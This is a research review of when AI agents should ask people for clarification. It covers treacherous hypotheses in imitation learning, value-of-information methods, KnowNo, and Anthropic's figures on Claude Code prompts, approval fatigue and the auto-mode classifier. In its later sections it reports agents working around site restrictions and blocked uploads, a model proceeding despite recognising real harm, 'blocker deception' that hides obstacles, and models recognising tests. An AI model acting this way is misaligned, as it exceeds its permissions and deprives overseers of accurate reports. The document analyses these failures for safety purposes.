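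If the addition takes 30 bits, the rival has about a billionth of the weight of the model it copies, so a rival built from the intended hypothesis adds very little to ε in Kosoy's formula. But a billionth is enough to affect an agent trained to maximize reward within a KL budget of an averaging imitator. If the imitator assigns some behaviour a probability of one in a billion, adopting that behaviour uses at most about 21 nats (the paper's unit for its budgets), however long the behaviour lasts.

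More training data makes this safer only by lengthening the shortest description of any event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The experiment with Mixtral shows the same pattern on a small scale. An agent playing a teacher learned to stay silent, using most of its KL budget to establish the silence at the start and very little to continue it. When the conversations were longer but the total budget stayed the same, the agent with a 20-nat budget gave empty replies even more often. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and preferred the original model's to this agent's 88.7% of the time, and to those of agents with a 10-nat budget 84.7% of the time.

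This supports the claim that a predictor allows simple, unwanted behaviour and that training for reward can produce it. It doesn't show that the highest-reward strategies are generally simple, which the theory also requires, because silence is simple whether or not it earns reward.

The asking imitator avoids the problem because it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns it, instead of the average. But if the plausible hypotheses have no action in common, every action gets a probability of zero, and the agent has to stop and ask. This is most likely in new situations, and the paper argues that simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the continuing need for human help may be a drawback, and they expect the method to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible.

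### What capability changes

A capable agent may ask fewer questions partly because it has learned more about people. Kosoy argued that if an algorithm is powerful enough to find a treacherous program, it should also be able to find a safe one that uses the same knowledge. The treacherous program contains the information that its prediction is false and that another hypothesis fits the data, so a program with that information could abstain instead. Hubinger doubted that training would find such a program. A search that makes small improvements to one network may reach a program with a simple goal much more easily than a program whose goal is to abstain at the right times.

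Better features also reduce the number of labels a learner needs for each concept. In the example with 100 features, knowing that only three mattered cut the number of labels needed from 100 to a few dozen at most. This fits the earlier image classifier results, in which copies of the larger BiT disagreed about half as often as copies of ResNet-50 on unfamiliar photographs. But less disagreement doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. More accurate language models choose the same wrong answers more often, and a system that compares them won't ask about those. Hubinger likewise expected networks trained the same way to become more alike as they grow, which would make a set of them a poor substitute for a range of hypotheses.

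A more capable agent can also consider more hypotheses, which raises the limit on the number of questions. Some of the extra questions are worth asking, because a less capable agent might leave the intended hypothesis off its shorter list, ask fewer questions, and settle on a wrong hypothesis.

A capable agent's actions also have larger effects. If better predictions reduce the chance of a mistake from 1% to 0.01%, but the loss from a mistake grows from 100 to 100,000 units, the expected loss from not asking rises from 1 unit to 10. The agent then has more reason to ask, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

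Ignoring implausible hypotheses can be most misleading when the danger is greatest. In the simulated game with explosions, Bengio and colleagues gave 1,024 theories equal starting weight, so their theorem's guarantee holds only for a threshold α below about one in 1,000. With much higher thresholds, the plausible set still overestimated the chance of harm more often than the theorem required, but mostly for safer actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, it usually underestimated the danger.

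In their latest theory, published in July 2026, Bengio and colleagues argue that accuracy and safety can improve together. They consider a predictor that is trained to approximate the posterior on a fixed dataset and gets no reward for what happens after people use its predictions. They argue that it could be dangerous only if it underestimated harm on many different questions and these errors fitted together. Such combinations of errors are rare among the predictors that training could start from, and training does not directly favor them. For instance, if a disaster required 100 particular errors, and each had an independent one-in-two chance, only one predictor in 2^100 would make them all.

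A treacherous hypothesis's errors are not independent, because one short description of a goal can produce all 100. The theorem assumes that dangerous predictors are sparse, but Christiano worries that a preference for short programs would make them common. The dispute about ε/δ therefore becomes a dispute over what the proof assumes about where training starts. More computing power doesn't settle it either. Bengio and colleagues note that more computation brings the predictor closer to the posterior given its data, and they leave harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data out of scope. If that posterior gives the intended hypothesis too little weight, a more powerful predictor will reproduce the error more closely.

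No experiment has yet measured how these effects combine as agents become more capable. Questions about ordinary preferences will probably become rarer, because an agent with a good model of people can answer most of them itself. Asking fewer questions is hardest to justify in new, high-stakes situations, where past data are least informative and small probabilities matter most.

### When the agent can predict the answer

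An agent that is nearly certain what a person would say gains little by asking. How confident it needs to be depends on the stakes, as the vase example showed, and its confidence also has to be justified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a system can be both wrong and overconfident if it fails to represent competing explanations.

People can check whether the agent gives the intended hypothesis enough weight by having it predict their answers to a random sample of questions before they reply. Out of 500 predictions made with 99% confidence, about five should be wrong. If 20 are wrong, the agent should ask more often. This check finds ordinary overconfidence, but probably not a treacherous hypothesis that predicts every answer correctly until a high-stakes question.

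Predicting a person's answer is also different from knowing what the person wants. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which a label means that harm occurred with one in which it means that somebody recorded harm. The two predict the same data as long as the recording works, so the data don't change their relative weights. If the recording fails, the data favour the second theory, although people meant the first. "What the owner wants" and "what the owner would say" can be just as hard to separate. The 2026 proposal is meant to separate such meanings by storing most text as a record that someone made a claim, and treating whether the claim is true as a separate unknown.

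An agent can skip the question if both interpretations recommend the same action. When they differ, it may need to tell the person something before asking. Suppose a robot's fast route has vases on it, and the owner would approve the route only because nobody has mentioned them. Correctly predicting that the owner would say "yes" is no reason for the robot to go ahead, and it should mention the vases before asking.

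## How often deployed agents ask, and what the questions cost people

AI agents built on language models already follow people's instructions to write code, send emails and shop online. An agent's hypotheses are the different possible readings of an instruction. Researchers have built methods for deciding when these readings conflict enough to justify asking the user a question. The AI company Anthropic has published figures on how often its coding agent asks questions and how people respond.

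### From a vague request to a question

Suppose a user tells an agent to "clear out the old reports in the shared folder". The agent considers several readings of the request and estimates a 70% chance that the user wants the reports deleted and a 30% chance that the user wants them moved to an archive. The right action scores 10 points. Archiving reports that the user wanted deleted scores 8, and deleting reports that the user wanted archived scores −50. Without asking, the agent would archive the reports, because archiving scores 8.6 on average and deleting scores −8. With a reliable answer from the user, it would always score 10, so asking is worth 1.4 points.

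The readings may also differ on what "old" means. If both meanings cover the same files, asking the user which one they meant is useless, because the answer wouldn't change what the agent does.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have a language model supply the numbers for this calculation. The model assigns a probability to each possible intention. For each candidate question, it predicts how a user with each intention would answer, then re-estimates the probabilities of the intentions given each possible answer. The agent then calculates the value of each question and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive, and repeats this after each reply. To limit the number of possible answers, it asks only yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

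A question is worth less if the user can easily undo a mistake. In the example, suppose the user can restore deleted reports from a backup, and a wrong deletion therefore still earns 7. Deleting is then worth 9.1 on average, and the question is worth only 0.9. If asking subtracts 1 point, the agent should ask when there is no backup and delete the reports when there is one. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in its method, REVOIR, which compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and perhaps hearing a complaint.

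In its tests on ambiguous questions, REVOIR keeps only about five readings at a time. The intended reading may not be among them, just as IDRL's sampled rewards may not include the intended reward. If the readings all agree, the agent acts without asking.

The agent also needs good questions to choose from. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) found that language models ask better questions if they first write out possible solutions. In a guessing game, the system lists 20 animals that fit the answers so far, writes five questions, and answers each one for every animal on the list. It then asks the question that divides the animals most evenly. The system made good guesses sooner this way than when the model wrote a question directly or picked the best of its own five.

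In this game, the system asked better questions when it gave all 20 hypotheses, each a different animal, equal weight than when it weighted them by the model's probabilities. Kobalczyk and colleagues take this as evidence that those probabilities favour answers other than the one the person has in mind.

In a second test, the possible solutions were computer programs. The system ran every candidate program on the same inputs and favored inputs that produced different outputs, so that a user could say which output was right. Differences in code that never changed the output didn't prompt questions. After four answers on each of 48 programming tasks, more of the system's programs passed hidden tests than when the model wrote its questions directly. The advantage was smaller for more capable models. The method has no rule for when to stop asking, and it gives a difference in formatting as much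 weight as a difference in whether a customer's data is deleted.

### Tests with simulated users

Dong and colleagues tested their agent on four tasks: guessing an animal from a list of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping from an incomplete description. They compared its method for deciding when to ask with alternatives that included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even after they had tuned the alternatives' settings.

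The method also asked more questions when the stakes were higher. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the agent kept asking about symptoms for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

It did badly when the penalty for asking was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 on the guessing and diagnosis tasks, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. An agent that knew the true value of each answer would not, on average, lower its score by asking, so this one probably overestimated what some answers were worth. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

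Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, where an agent prepares meals for people with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Without examples of other people's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% of preferences for one group of simulated people and 49.5% for another. This nearly matched the results of an agent that always asked, and REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions. With examples, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% and 56.0%. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

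These are large reductions in the number of questions, but more than 40% of the preferences remained unsatisfied. The agent that always asked did no better, so many of the failures must have come from asking the wrong things or planning poorly, rather than from asking too little.

On a set of ambiguous factual questions, methods that maximized information gave answers almost as good as REVOIR's, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on this and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods.

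When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR at five levels of reasoning effort, more reasoning did not make it ask more questions. It asked very few at any setting above "low". Its answers improved only slightly and unevenly, so the extra reasoning had not simply resolved the ambiguities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model spent this effort on improving its answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question.

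Language models played the users in these tests, so the tests don't measure how tired people get of answering. In 72 of 89 cases on the factual questions, human checkers agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer.

### A calibrated list of options

KnowNo, an earlier robotics system, limits how often a robot misunderstands an instruction (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, *Robots That Ask For Help*, 2023). A language model proposes several possible next actions, and the robot keeps those that are plausible enough. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, but if more than one remains, it asks a person.

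KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal prediction, the technique that Taylor and colleagues had found too weak for catastrophic risks. Designers might collect 199 practice tasks, label the right action in each, and record the probability that the model gave to that action. For a 95% guarantee, the threshold is the tenth lowest of these probabilities. If that is 12%, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 12%.

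The guarantee holds because a new task from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the ranking's 200 places. The robot discards the right action only if the task falls in one of the bottom ten, which happens at most 5% of the time.

For example, a person asks for "the cup" when there are two on the table. If the model gives the red cup 50% and the blue one 42%, the robot keeps both options and asks. If it gives them 88% and 7%, the robot brings the red cup. A better model gives the right action a high probability more often, so the robot asks fewer questions. With a poor model, the threshold for keeping an option is lower, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

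The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, which is an advantage over REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues. But the right action must be among the proposals, and new tasks must resemble the practice ones. An agent that searches for unusual plans may break the second condition.

Stricter guarantees also require more labelled tasks. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19, a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999, and limiting the risk of missing the right action to one in a million requires at least 999,999. People would have to provide all those labels before the robot started work.

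The same threshold also applies whether a wrong choice would spill some water or poison somebody. Dong and colleagues criticize this family of methods for leaving out the stakes. The 2026 methods improve on it mainly by including the stakes, but they no longer guarantee a success rate.

### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on agents in real use, with much of its data from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

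Anthropic used Claude to classify why the agent stopped. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Another 21% were to collect test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to request passwords or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. So most of these questions weren't about what the request meant, though a choice between approaches can matter just as much to the user.

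Some user interruptions probably supplied information that the agent could have asked for. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. The most common reason, accounting for 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. If that share also holds for experienced users, they interrupted for this reason in about 3% of turns, though some of those interruptions corrected plain errors.

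Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. The counts also depend on product features, such as a mode where the agent presents a plan before starting work.

In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask before roughly eight in every thousand, but it would have to recognise them. These figures rely on Claude's own classification, and nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of a file.

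### When people stop reading the questions

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had changed the settings. Unlike questions about a vague request, these prompts appear whether or not the agent is uncertain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

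Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But by June 2026, 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

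To find out how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command.

An approval from such a reviewer carries very little information. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. An approval then lowers the chance that the command is dangerous only from 0.1% to about 0.09%, so asking has almost no value, even when a careful answer would be very useful.

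Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Reducing the number of prompts would help, but even early on testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so this kind of review would still be far from reliable.

People may take more care with questions about a whole plan than with questions about a single command. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan also contains more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't reflect care alone. Still, it suggests that one question about a plan can get a more useful answer than dozens about its individual steps.

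Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking for permission. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026.

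The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that they had rejected. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block.

In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful if they had been. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

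The classifier can also fail when a question would be most useful. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it lacks context about the environment. In the shared folder example, it might allow a command that deletes old reports because the user asked to clear them out. The classifier can replace many permission prompts, but the agent still has to notice that the user may have wanted the reports archived.

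### Agents that work around an obstacle

An agent can learn something about what people want from a restriction, without asking anyone. If a website requires permission to see certain data, its owner has in effect already said no to anyone without permission. However, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around such restrictions instead of stopping. The cases involved real websites, though Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

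An agent might do this because it never considered that the restriction applied to it, or because it considered this and continued anyway. Only the first would be a failure to notice a hypothesis. In a separate assessment of incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model's environment was real. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely and still went ahead, though in some of the incidents models tried to stop. A better list of hypotheses would not have helped in the edited case, which fits Christiano's view that the difficulty lies in motivation rather than inference.

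Auto mode could have the same problem. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent may look for another way to do the task, which may be safer or just harder for the classifier to recognise. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public site. The classifier blocked this, and the system asked the user what to do next. The user could have answered that question when the upload first failed.

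Agents can also finish a task without saying that something went wrong. In two tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls one of its test categories "blocker deception". Such omissions undermine methods like REVOIR that ask fewer questions by relying on corrections, because people can't correct a mistake that the agent has hidden.

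### Newer models and unnoticed disagreements

None of these figures shows that newer models are getting steadily better or worse at asking. Among Anthropic's own employees, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. But an intervention isn't the same as a question from the agent, and the employees had also become more experienced. In public use, the longest stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so changes in how people used the agent probably explain part of it.

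The comparison of GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra covers two generations, but it measures reports about obstacles rather than questions about what the user wanted. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves more carefully in tests, the tests will overestimate how often it stops to ask in ordinary use.

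An agent may also ask few questions either because it correctly infers what users want or because it overlooks the alternatives. Suppose one agent correctly infers that its user wants old reports archived, while another considers only deletion and happens to work for a user who wants them deleted. Neither asks a question, and both satisfy their users. The second agent's error appears only when it deletes reports that a user wanted archived, and even then it is recorded only if someone notices that they are gone.

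Researchers can measure some of these failures by planting ambiguities in a task and counting how many the agent asks about. The factual questions used to test REVOIR work roughly this way, because each comes with a list of things the user might have meant. But the test can't measure how often an agent misses a meaning that the people who wrote the lists also missed.
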